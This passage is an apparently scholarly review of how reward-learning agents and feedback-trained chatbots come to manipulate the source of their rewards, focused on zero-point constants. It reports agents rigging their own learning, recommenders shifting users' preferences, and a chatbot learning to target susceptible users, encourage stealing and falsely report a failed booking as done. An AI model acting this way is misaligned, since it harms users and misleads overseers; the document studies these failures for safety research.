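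There is still a good reason to define the property by averages. *Probabilities, weights, sums: pretty much the same for reward functions* points out that, if an agent will learn nothing more about its rewards, assigning a probability of one half to each of two functions leads to the same choices as being certain of their average. In the garden, however, the robot acts after hearing the answer, and by then it has one of two different functions, depending on the answer, instead of the mixture.

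### Manipulation that constants do not touch

Fixed expected credences make an agent indifferent to constants, but they don't stop it from interfering with what it learns. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side the agent plays. After heads it plays white, and its reward is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. After tails it plays black, and its reward function is 1 minus the first one. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

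The expected final credence in each function is 1/2 with or without the swap, so adding a constant to either function changes the expected utility of both plans by half that constant and can't affect which plan the agent prefers. The agent still has a strong reason to swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. If it would otherwise succeed in 60% of its games, swapping lets it succeed in nearly all of them by playing badly.

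In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggests understanding the two properties in terms of medical trials. A drug that helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, although it affects every patient. On this reading, the agent's decision has no average effect on its reward function if the learning process is unriggable, and no effect in any individual case if the process is uninfluenceable. The chess swap resembles the drug because it changes the reward function in opposite directions after heads and after tails.

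The same thing can happen with time instead of skill. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* mentions an AI that forces a person to answer a question at random, which leaves the AI's expected credences unchanged. An AI might do this to avoid waiting. For example, suppose a household robot's owner will be home in an hour and is equally likely to ask for tidying or cooking. If the robot sets its own switch by tossing a coin, each task still has a probability of one half, and the robot gains an hour of work.

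Armstrong found a subtler case by combining values with facts. The agent is again evenly split between cake and death, but now it can make three of one or one of the other, and it will learn which is easier to make before it has to decide. If it learns nothing more about its values, it will make three of the easy one, which has an even chance of being the right thing, so its expected utility is 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source would, if asked, say that the right thing is the hard one. The agent would then make only one item, for a utility of 1, so it avoids asking. If the source would instead name the easy one, the agent would expect 3 and want to ask. The set-up is symmetric between cake and death, so the agent's expected credence in each is 1/2 whether or not it asks, and adding a constant to either utility function doesn't affect that choice.

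An earlier form of this puzzle is called "ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death". The agent gets one attempt at producing either one cake or one death. The easy task always succeeds and the hard one succeeds one time in ten, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Either attempt has an average success chance of 0.55, and because the agent gives each utility function a credence of one half, its expected utility is 0.275. It then overhears someone it trusts say that the morally correct task is the hard one. Its credences in cake and death don't change, but it can no longer expect more than 0.1, even if it learns everything else, so it would supposedly have preferred to silence the speaker.

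Readers objected that this is just bad news. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, and a trusted person reports that it is worth 0.1. The agent's expectations fall, but preventing the report would not have made the action any better. The reply was that values can work differently in an agent of this design. A child may know that its mother would forbid taking a cookie, but think it is allowed until she does, and so take the cookie without asking.

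As first stated, the puzzle favours the readers. If the agent doesn't know which remark it will overhear, it expects 0.05 after "the hard task" and 0.5 after "the easy task", assuming it learns nothing further. The average is 0.275, the same as before, so it has no reason to cover its ears. If it knows which remark is coming, an ordinary Bayesian would already have taken the content into account. The trouble arises only if the remark *creates* the link between what is right and what is hard, as the mother's "no" makes the cookie forbidden. Then listening changes which function is right in each situation but not the overall odds, as the swap does in chess.

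To exclude such cases, Armstrong strengthens the conservation law. The probability that a utility function is correct, given any fact, must not depend on the agent's action. In the example, if death is the easy option, asking would rule out death as the right value. Under the stronger law, not asking must rule it out too, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant. The chess agent violates this law because, after heads, it ends up with one function if it has swapped and the other if it hasn't. Armstrong concedes that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger law, and that the law may be too strong to be useful unless it is restricted to certain facts.

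Uninfluenceable processes rule out the chess swap and similar cases, but they don't prevent an agent from learning the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* notes that "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is a process that never learns anything. Uninfluenceable processes also don't stop an agent from manipulating people for other reasons. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that certainty, but it still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs to make the teacher smile.

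### Giving up reward under every function

A riggable process can lead to behaviour that is hard to defend, whatever the agent ought to want. Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another if all its possible outcomes are worse than all of the other's, according to every reward function the agent could learn. The child did this by giving up a point under both functions to hear "banker".

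By their Proposition 6, the best policy in an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. The proof is easy to sketch when the expected final credences $q_i$ are the same for every policy. Suppose policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ with certainty under every function. For each function $R_i$, choose a number $g_i$ below every score $\pi$ can get and above every score $\pi'$ can get. Because both policies have the same $q_i$, the value of $\pi$ is more than $\sum_i q_i g_i$ and the value of $\pi'$ is less than that same sum, so an agent that maximises value won't choose $\pi'$.

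The paper assumes only that the process is unriggable, which is not quite enough. Its proof extends the numbers $g_i$ from single functions to their averages, and this fails when two different mixtures have the same average. In a small counterexample, the agent goes left or right, a fair coin is flipped, and the agent then learns one of four functions.

| Function | The agent learns it after | Left, heads | Left, tails | Right, heads | Right, tails |
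|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, heads | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| B | Left, tails | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | Right, heads | 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| D | Right, tails | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

A and B have the same average as C and D, 2 for going left and −1 for going right, so the process is unriggable. Going left scores 0 whichever way the coin falls, because the agent learns A after heads and B after tails. Going right always scores 1, so the agent goes right, even though all four functions rate every outcome on the left above every outcome on the right. The zero point is again responsible, since subtracting any constant greater than 1 from C and D makes the agent go left. The proposition still holds if we require expected credences to be fixed, which they aren't in this example.

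A process is riggable exactly when some *relabelling* makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty (Theorem 7). A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves averages, so if one function was halfway between two others, its replacement is halfway between their replacements.

To prove that every riggable process has such a relabelling, the paper finds the last point at which the agent's action can still change the average function it expects to learn. At that point, some two actions $a$ and $a'$ lead to different averages. The proof replaces every reward function with one that gives its own fixed reward for taking $a$, 1 more for taking $a'$, and 0 for never reaching this choice or doing something else there. It sets the fixed rewards so that the average function which $a$ leads to gives 1 for $a$, while the average function which $a'$ leads to gives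 −1 for $a$ and therefore 0 for $a'$. The agent then values $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, so it takes $a$, even though every new function gives a higher reward for $a'$.

For the child who knows what both parents will say, this construction gives a banker function that assigns 1 to asking the mother and 2 to asking the father, and a doctor function that assigns −1 and 0. The two functions differ by a constant, so both rank asking the father higher. The child still asks the mother, because her answer selects the banker function and scores 1, while the father's answer selects the doctor function and scores 0. The construction behind the theorem therefore relies only on the zero-point effect. The other half of the theorem, that only riggable processes can go wrong in this way, depends on Proposition 6 and needs the same repair.

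The theorem counts less against riggable processes than it may seem to, because the relabelled functions can be quite unlike the ones a designer had in mind. A riggable process may do no harm with the functions it actually has. But ordinary functions can also lead to harm. A comment under *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can give a person heroin straight away or ask first. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a function worth 5 for giving and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a function worth −1 for giving and 1 for asking. The two functions differ only by a constant of 6, and asking is better by 2 under both, but the agent compares 5 with 1 and gives the drug. Subtracting more than 4 from the first function would make the agent ask.

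### Can every unriggable process be read as honest learning?

Unriggability is weaker than uninfluenceability, but Theorem 4 shows that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every complete history. A policy's value depends only on those two things, so both processes have the same best policies.

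*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this by modifying the example of the child whose parents answer independently. Suppose instead that a ghost has an opinion about the child's career, and that it possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask and answers through them. Nothing changes from the child's side, since it still asks one parent and hears "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability. But the child's question is now about an existing fact, the ghost's opinion.

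The same construction works for the chess agent. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. In one, white ought to win, and the coin will land heads if the agent leaves its reward functions alone and tails if it swaps them. In the other, black ought to win, and the coin will do the reverse. The agent sees a fair coin either way. In all four combinations of environment and choice, the environment alone now determines the reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable. The swap changes only which side the agent plays, and the agent sensibly prefers to play the side that is supposed to lose. It behaves exactly as before. Whether we call this manipulation depends on whether the coin really responds to the agent's decision, which an ordinary coin doesn't do.

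The paper's own construction is equally odd. It keeps the four environments for the independent parents, but the right function in BB becomes $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$, where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor functions. In BD and DB it is the average of the two. A child who hears "banker" from its mother is in BB or BD, and the average of those two environments' functions is $R_B$. If the parents write their answers down beforehand and the child sees both after choosing whom to ask, the construction also needs twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice alters what the parents have already written. The theorem preserves only averages, so adding constants to the functions can still matter in the garden with the compromise hypothesis. The uninfluenceable process that matches it has different credences or different functions.

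A chance discovery can make the zero point matter for one kind of process but not the other. Suppose the child may find its mother's diary before it asks anyone, and that reading it will move the probability of her saying "banker" to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The probability that its father says "banker" stays at 0.5. The child can now ask its mother if she is likely to say "banker" and its father if she isn't, for an expected final credence in banking of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. With the opposite policy it is 0.3. A constant $c$ on the banker function used to add $0.5c$ to the value of every policy. It now adds $0.7c$ to one of these and $0.3c$ to the other, so the zero point matters again. If the child found the ghost's diary instead, it would revise its expectations of both parents equally, and the constant would still cancel.

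## What have experiments shown?

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child's choice of career on a computer. The simulation is small enough that we can check its results by hand and work out how adding a constant would have changed them. Other researchers have since trained recommender systems and language models on feedback that the systems can influence, and found that they learn to influence it. None of these later experiments tests whether a difference in baselines causes the behaviour.

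### The child on a grid

The agent moves one square at a time on a grid four squares wide and three high. It starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Some money, worth 10 under the banker function, is directly to the north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function, is directly to the south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 under both functions. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten turns.

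As before, the agent believes the first parent it asks. If it asks nobody, its credence in each function stays at one half. Armstrong and colleagues compare this standard agent with one that always pursues the career the mother would name. They treat the mother's answer as correct and score both agents by it.

Both agents use Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Each agent tries a random action a tenth of the time. Armstrong and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times, with four beliefs about what the parents will say.

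| What the agents believe | What the standard agent learns to do | Value by its own calculation | Score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" (riggable) | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" (riggable) | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent (unriggable but influenceable) | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
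| Parents agree, on either career (uninfluenceable) | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent asks a pointless question. It already knows that the mother will say "banker", but its credence changes only when it hears her say it, so it spends five turns walking to her and back to the money. The comparison agent takes the money on its first turn. The standard agent would have gained 0.4 under either function by doing the same, so it sacrifices reward with certainty.

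The second row shows the same problem as *Cake, or death!*. If the agent asks the father and fetches the stethoscope, it gets 1 minus 0.1 for each of three turns, or 0.7. If it asks nobody, the money still counts for half of 10, so the agent gets 5 minus 0.1 for one turn, or 4.9. It therefore avoids asking and collects the money, which is worthless by the standard both parents would have given the agent.

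With independent answers, the agent asks the father because he is closer, which saves two turns. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong prize and scores −0.3. Its average over the four combinations of answers is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45. This loss depends on the assumption that the mother is right, which the experiment stipulates without independent justification. If either parent's word could settle the matter, the standard agent would have the better policy, averaging 5.2 against 5.0.

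The best policies follow from the payoffs alone, but the 1,000 runs show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them without being designed to favor manipulation. It did so slowly in the unriggable case.

### Moving the zero point

Armstrong and colleagues used only one pair of zero points. To see the effect of choosing others, suppose we add a constant $k$ to the doctor function's total for every episode. The table gives the value the standard agent calculates for the best plan of each kind.

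| Plan | Both will say "doctor" | Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the father | $0.7 + k$ | $0.7 + k$ | $5.2 + 0.5k$ |
| Ask the mother | $0.5 + k$ | $9.5$ | $5.0 + 0.5k$ |
| Ask nobody | $4.9 + 0.5k$ | $4.9 + 0.5k$ | $4.9 + 0.5k$ |

If both parents will say "doctor", the agent starts asking once $k$ exceeds 8.4, because $0.5k$ then exceeds 4.2. It then fetches the stethoscope, and its score, measured by the mother's answer, rises from −0.1 to 0.7.

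If the parents disagree, the agent switches from the mother to the father once $k$ exceeds 8.8. This time the switch makes things worse, since the agent's score, judged by the mother's answer, falls from 9.5 to −0.3. A designer who wanted tolerable behaviour under both beliefs would have to set $k$ between 8.4 and 8.8.

No value of $k$ stops the agent from asking the pointless question. When the parents disagree, asking nobody is never the best plan. At $k = 8.8$, where the other two plans tie at 9.5, asking nobody is worth only 9.3. Changing $k$ can change which parent the agent visits, but it can't make the agent act on an answer it has only predicted.

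When the parents' answers are independent or the parents agree, every plan gains $0.5k$ and the agent always asks the father, as the condition on expected final credences predicts. However, with independent answers the agent still scores 2.45 where 5.0 was possible.

The constant must be added once per episode for this to work. Reinforcement learning usually gives rewards turn by turn, and adding 0.2 per turn to both functions would turn the penalty for moving into a gain of 0.1. An agent certain of its career would then delay taking its prize for as long as the ten-turn limit allowed. This can happen even with a single reward function and no uncertainty, because episodes differ in length and a constant per turn adds more reward to longer ones.

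### A model in which the person changes

In the gridworld, only the agent's credences change, and the reward functions stay fixed. A recommender system or chatbot may instead change the preferences of the person it serves. Carroll and colleagues developed a general model of this, called the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. At each step, the world is in some state and the person is in some cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action affects both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can have different scores in different cognitive states.

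In this model, a system influences a person if the person's reward functions evolve differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

Their Theorem 1 covers a simple case with two reward functions, where a particular action moves the person from the first to the second for good. The system scores each step as it did in Bob's case, by the person's current function. Let $\bar r_{\text{after}}$ be the average reward per step that some policy can achieve after the change, judged by the new function, and let $\bar r_{\text{before}}$ be the best average it can achieve without ever causing the change, judged by the old one. If

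$$\bar r_{\text{after}} - \bar r_{\text{before}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, the system has an incentive to cause the change, provided that it plans far enough ahead.

The inequality compares a level on one function with a level on another, so the zero points matter. Adding $c$ per step to the new function raises the left side by exactly $c$. Suppose a video service earns 3 points a day from a viewer with their present tastes. It could cultivate other tastes by giving up 20 points once, but would then earn only 2 points a day, so it has no reason to do so. If we add $c$ to the function for the new tastes, cultivating them gives a higher total in the long run whenever $c$ is more than 1. The service makes up the lost 20 points in 20 days with $c = 2$, and in 200 days with $c = 1.1$. A service with a short planning horizon may therefore leave the viewer's tastes alone even when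 the constant would lead it to change them over a longer one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could have when preferences change. They do not examine which objectives depend on the zero points, but if the number of steps is fixed, we can find out by checking whether the policy affects how much weight each reward function gets.

| Objective | What scores each step | Can a constant on one function change the choice? |
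|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The function the person has at that step | Yes |
| Final reward | The function the person has at the end | Yes |
| Initial reward | The function the person had at the start | No |
| Natural shifts | The functions the person would have had if the system had done nothing | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | The function at that step, but the system may not alter how the functions evolve | No |
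| Myopic reward | The present function, looking one step ahead | No |
| Privileged reward | One function that the designer picks in advance | No |
| ParetoUD | Every function separately, and none may rate the policy below doing nothing | No |

Carroll and colleagues compare the two objectives that depend on the zero point to existing training methods. They liken training recommender systems by reinforcement learning to the first, and the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons to either the second or the myopic objective, depending on how one reads the procedure.

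The other six objectives also have problems. A myopic recommender will serve clickbait, because the viewer's loss of trust comes later than the click. The initial-reward objective can push someone into a life they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an AI assistant motivates a man named Derek to become the poet he longs to be, but he then finds that he dislikes it. The assistant keeps him writing because it still follows his original reward function. Neither failure depends on constants. The more cautious objectives avoid some of these problems because they permit the system few or no actions.

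### Systems trained on feedback they can influence

The first experimental evidence came from simulated recommender systems. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) showed that, on a simple media recommendation problem, plain Q-learning can find a policy that changes simulated users' content preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) scored such systems using more than one set of preferences.

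| Preferences that supply the score | Ordinary recommender | Recommender penalised for shifting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The second row is better evidence than the first. In the second row, both systems are scored by the same initial preferences, so adding a constant to those preferences would not change the gap of 6.29. The ordinary recommender therefore served its users' original tastes much worse. In the first row, each system is scored by the preferences it helped to produce. The ordinary recommender's lead of 2.21 there compares levels on different utility functions, and a different baseline for either could erase it. The table supports the claim that the ordinary recommender moved people away from what they had wanted, but not that they were more satisfied afterwards.

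In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind on language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, and let it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the bottom-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

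Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users to gamble or steal if they wanted encouragement, and it told users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In the therapy conversations, it learned to target the users who would reward harmful advice, even when they made up only 2% of users, and treated the others properly. It could learn to use an arbitrary cue, such as whether a user's profile suggested a liking for red or for blue, when that was the only difference between the two kinds of user. When their profiles and opening messages did not differ, it used the conversation itself, and behaved harmfully towards 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the rest. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

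The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little to improve the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training examples. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking anything.

Most of this is not a change of values. A user who wants to hear that stealing is fine has the same preferences before and after the conversation, and the chatbot is exploiting a flaw in the feedback. Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming" to distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes to what a person values. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a related result for models that compete for the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social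 media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models were deceptive even when instructed to stay truthful. These results also measure what wins approval, and could occur without anyone in the audience acquiring new preferences.

The chatbot can also influence the *reward model*, a second model that developers train to predict which replies people prefer and then use to score the chatbot. In some versions of this method, developers keep retraining the reward model on the chatbot's newest replies, so the chatbot affects how it will later be scored. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) find that it helps if the chatbot takes this influence into account, whereas the gridworld might lead one to expect trouble.

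They split the effect of a change in the chatbot into two parts, its effect on the present reward and its effect on how the reward model will change. Standard training uses only the first part. The chatbot then exploits replies that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those replies can reinforce the error. Restoring the second part helps because, in their simplified version, it is proportional to

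$$-\,(r - U),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for a reply and $U$ is its true utility. An overrated reply gets a penalty, since retraining should eventually bring its score down.

One experiment tested the correction on a Llama model with one billion parameters over 500 rounds, using a frozen copy of the model in place of human judges. Another language model then compared the corrected and standard chatbots' answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the corrected chatbot won 63.2% of the comparisons. However, it could consult the frozen judge when it picked replies to train on, which a developer with real users couldn't do freely. A corrected version without this access won 54.6%, with 374 ties.

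The result doesn't contradict the gridworld, where the child's choice of parent determines which utility function counts. Retraining in this model always aims at the one true utility function, $U$, so there is no second baseline that could be higher. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) notes this limit and studies a loop in which a model's outputs also shape what people prefer, and those preferences determine which outputs the next model trains on. The zero-point problem could arise in such a loop.

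### Evidence from real users

Preferences also shift outside simulations. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute conversation. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose an AI, whether or not they had wanted one at first. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

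Random assignment makes it credible that the conversations caused the change, but it doesn't establish whether participants' values changed. Someone who expected a cold machine and met a sympathetic one may have kept the same values and corrected a factual mistake, as the sandwich drone does when it checks an address. The study also concerns AI's effect on people, and it doesn't show a system learning to cause the shift because the system benefits from it.

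Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studies influence in the other direction, where user behaviour retrains the system. A short-video platform ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo's explanation is that the campaign revealed an existing demand for the promoted content, which the algorithm would not otherwise have found, and that the algorithm updated its recommendations to match.

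Several findings suggest that ordinary user feedback could reward models for influencing people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. After discussing a real conflict with a flattering model, participants were more convinced they were right, less inclined to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to real conversations that a classifier had flagged for their potential to disempower the user than to conversations in general. Developers who train on such ratings would be rewarding behaviour that may disempower users.

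Researchers disagree about whether this explains the flattery in current models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that flattery arises mainly in the earlier stages of training, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate sample answers, rather than from data about which replies users prefer. If so, flattery in a finished model is weak evidence that the model learned to steer its feedback. This objection does not apply to the experiments by Williams and colleagues, who measured the same model before and after training it on feedback.

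### What a test of the baseline would need

These studies show that training can lead a system to influence the source of its feedback. None of them varies the baseline, so we can't tell how much of the influence comes from differences in the baseline. The zero-point effect could lead a system to seek out users with changed preferences because they give higher scores whatever it does, but the system might also seek them out because it can do more for them or because they are easier to deceive.

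One simulation by Williams and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the zero point. A simulated user asks a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides. The researchers had the user enjoy the experience, which can raise the ratings for the rest of the conversation, and the chatbot learned to play down the risks so that more users would go ahead. A user who gives higher ratings after smoking, whatever the chatbot says next, is almost the same as a user with a higher baseline. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

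In an invented example, every user rates the chatbot's first reply 6. Users who go ahead rate the second reply 8, and those who don't rate it 6, so their conversations average 7 and 6 respectively. If the chatbot's persuasion raises the share of users who go ahead from 20% to 80%, its expected rating rises from 6.2 to 6.8. If we subtract 2 from every rating that a user gives after going ahead, both kinds of conversation average 6 and persuasion gains nothing. If we subtract 3 instead, persuasion lowers the expected rating from 5.9 to 5.6, so the chatbot does better by talking users out of going ahead. Neither subtraction changes which second reply a given user likes best.

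An experimenter could run this test by changing one line of the simulation. If the harmful advice faded and then reversed as the subtraction grew, the baseline would be causing it. If the advice persisted, the cause would be something else, such as users giving higher ratings to first replies that leave out the risks. The test is much harder with real users, because nobody sets their baselines. If a person's ratings rise from 6 to 8 after their tastes change, the chatbot may be serving them better, or they may just be rating everything two points higher.

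## Can evidence about preferences show where the zero lies?

When a user's ratings rise from 6 to 8 after a change of taste, asking the user for more comparisons won't show whether anything improved. Even if the user compared thousands of pairs of replies before the change and thousands more after it, we would learn only how each set of tastes ranks the replies and by what margins. Adding 2 to every score under the new tastes wouldn't change any of these comparisons. Some other kinds of evidence do depend on the zero point, though the zero they reveal isn't always the one we need.

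### What different data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of a reward function each kind of data can reveal, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. In the paper's setting, an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. A *trajectory* is the complete record of its moves.

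Suppose we watch an expert who usually, but not always, picks the better action. We can choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$ and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which rewards shrink for each step of delay. Whatever this adds when the agent enters a state, it takes away again when the agent leaves. A trajectory that starts in $s_0$ therefore just loses $\Phi(s_0)$ from its total. Nothing the expert does can change where it started, so it behaves the same way under both reward functions, and each starting state has a constant that no amount of watching will reveal.

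People can reveal more by comparing complete trajectories, including ones with different starting states. Their answers show how the starting states' constants differ, which leaves only a single constant, shared by all trajectories, undetermined.

| What people provide | What stays unknown about the level of the totals |
|---|---|
| An expert's actions, with occasional errors | A separate constant for each starting state |
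| Comparisons between complete trajectories | One constant for all trajectories |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | One constant for all trajectories, and the unit |
| Comparisons between fragments of any length, including empty ones | Nothing |
| The exact total of each complete trajectory | Nothing |

Comparisons between fragments show where the zero lies because the model gives an empty fragment, in which nothing happens, a total of exactly 0. With a standard amount of noise in people's answers, the probability that someone prefers a fragment with total $G$ to an empty one is $e^G/(e^G+1)$, which is 50% for a total of 0 and 73% for a total of 1. If we add 2 to the reward for a single step that was worth 1, the predicted probability rises from 73% to 95%, and we can check which prediction matches people's answers. Comparing a short fragment with a longer one also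 works, because a constant added to every step is counted more times in the longer one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) therefore treats such constants as harmless only when episode length is fixed or controlled.

This method gives each reward function a zero, but only by stipulating that an empty fragment is worth 0 under all of them. A banker and a doctor can each tell us which parts of their working day they would rather skip, but we can't learn from their answers whether skipping an hour is as good for the banker as it is for the doctor, which the child in the career example would need to know.

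Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates an ambiguity if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Finding the best policy for a single reward function in a fixed environment tolerates an unknown added constant, but finding it for a riggable mixture of reward functions doesn't, because adding a constant to only one of them can change which policy is best. The child asked its mother under the original banker function and its father after we subtracted 9 from that function. A banker comparing complete careers would give the same answers under both versions, so even unlimited comparisons within each function can't show which parent the child should ask.

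### A constant for every prompt

Developers of chatbots often collect a narrower kind of comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They usually fit a reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

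$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} .$$

Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the scores of all answers to prompt $x$ multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{c(x)}$, so the prediction stays the same and the comparisons cannot determine $c(x)$. Each prompt works like a starting state, and nobody compares trajectories with different starts. The same problem can arise between whole subjects. If people only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data give no basis for comparing scores across the two, a limitation that *ResponseRank* (2025) notes.

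The constants are harmless if the chatbot answers single prompts from a fixed dataset. They add $\sum_x P(x)\,c(x)$ to its expected score whatever it answers, because its answers don't affect the probability $P(x)$ of each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its derivation works because a term that depends only on the prompt cancels when the two answers are compared.

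In a longer conversation, the chatbot's answer affects what the user writes next, and the next prompt includes everything written so far. If training adds up the scores of all the answers, the constants contribute

$$\sum_x c(x)\,n_x(\pi),$$

where $n_x(\pi)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ leads to prompt $x$. This has the same form as the term that failed to cancel earlier, with prompts in place of value hypotheses.

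Suppose a user asks for help with a form, and a reward model scores a clear first answer 2 and a vague one 1. After the clear answer the user says thank you, and after the vague one the user asks again. The best second reply scores 1 in either case, so the total is 3 with the clear answer and 2 with the vague one. If we add 2 to the score of every reply to the repeated question, the total with the vague answer rises to 4, which is higher than the clear answer's 3. The reward model still fits every comparison exactly as well as before.

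*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) makes the same point about learning from demonstrations. A model can learn exactly how an expert ranks the actions in each state and still leave the state's offset unknown. In a task with several steps, that offset may change which policy is best, unless it has the self-cancelling form built from $\Phi$. For learning from comparisons, *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) finds that the cancellation in Direct Preference Optimization fails over several turns.

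A conversation can also change the user's tastes. The earlier messages then give the reward model information about the user's current tastes, and $c(x)$ acts as the zero point of those tastes. Training a chatbot on whole conversations would reward it for cultivating tastes that happen to have a high $c(x)$.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training in which the constants could have this effect. The reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and the chatbot's reward is the average score. The chatbot learned to game the scores by asking several questions in one reply and by phrasing questions as a choice between options. Both habits affect the user's next message. But they are poor evidence that the constants matter, because they also appeared in single-turn training, where the constants cancel.

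### What the constants contain in practice

The comparisons don't determine the constants, but a trained reward model still outputs definite numbers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested in *Poolwise* whether those numbers are informative. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each scored all the answers, and the researchers kept each model's top 30%, regardless of prompt. These answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

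The researchers then estimated each prompt's average score from a separate set of answers and subtracted it, which changes only the constants and keeps the ranking within each prompt. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on comparisons and by 0.07 to 0.15 points for the three trained on ratings. So the constants were informative even in models whose training objective didn't determine them. A likely reason is that one network scores every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt affects its scores for others.

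Training on ratings determines the constants directly, because a model that must predict the rating itself will be wrong by $c(x)$ if we add $c(x)$ to its scores. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some models to match each prompt's average rating and others to match only the differences within a prompt. The first group selected answers rated about 0.1 points higher. The second group was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, so the usual test of a reward model would have favoured the models that selected lower-rated answers. *WildReward* (2026) also aims for scores that are comparable across prompts, by learning from absolute feedback in real conversations instead of from pairs.

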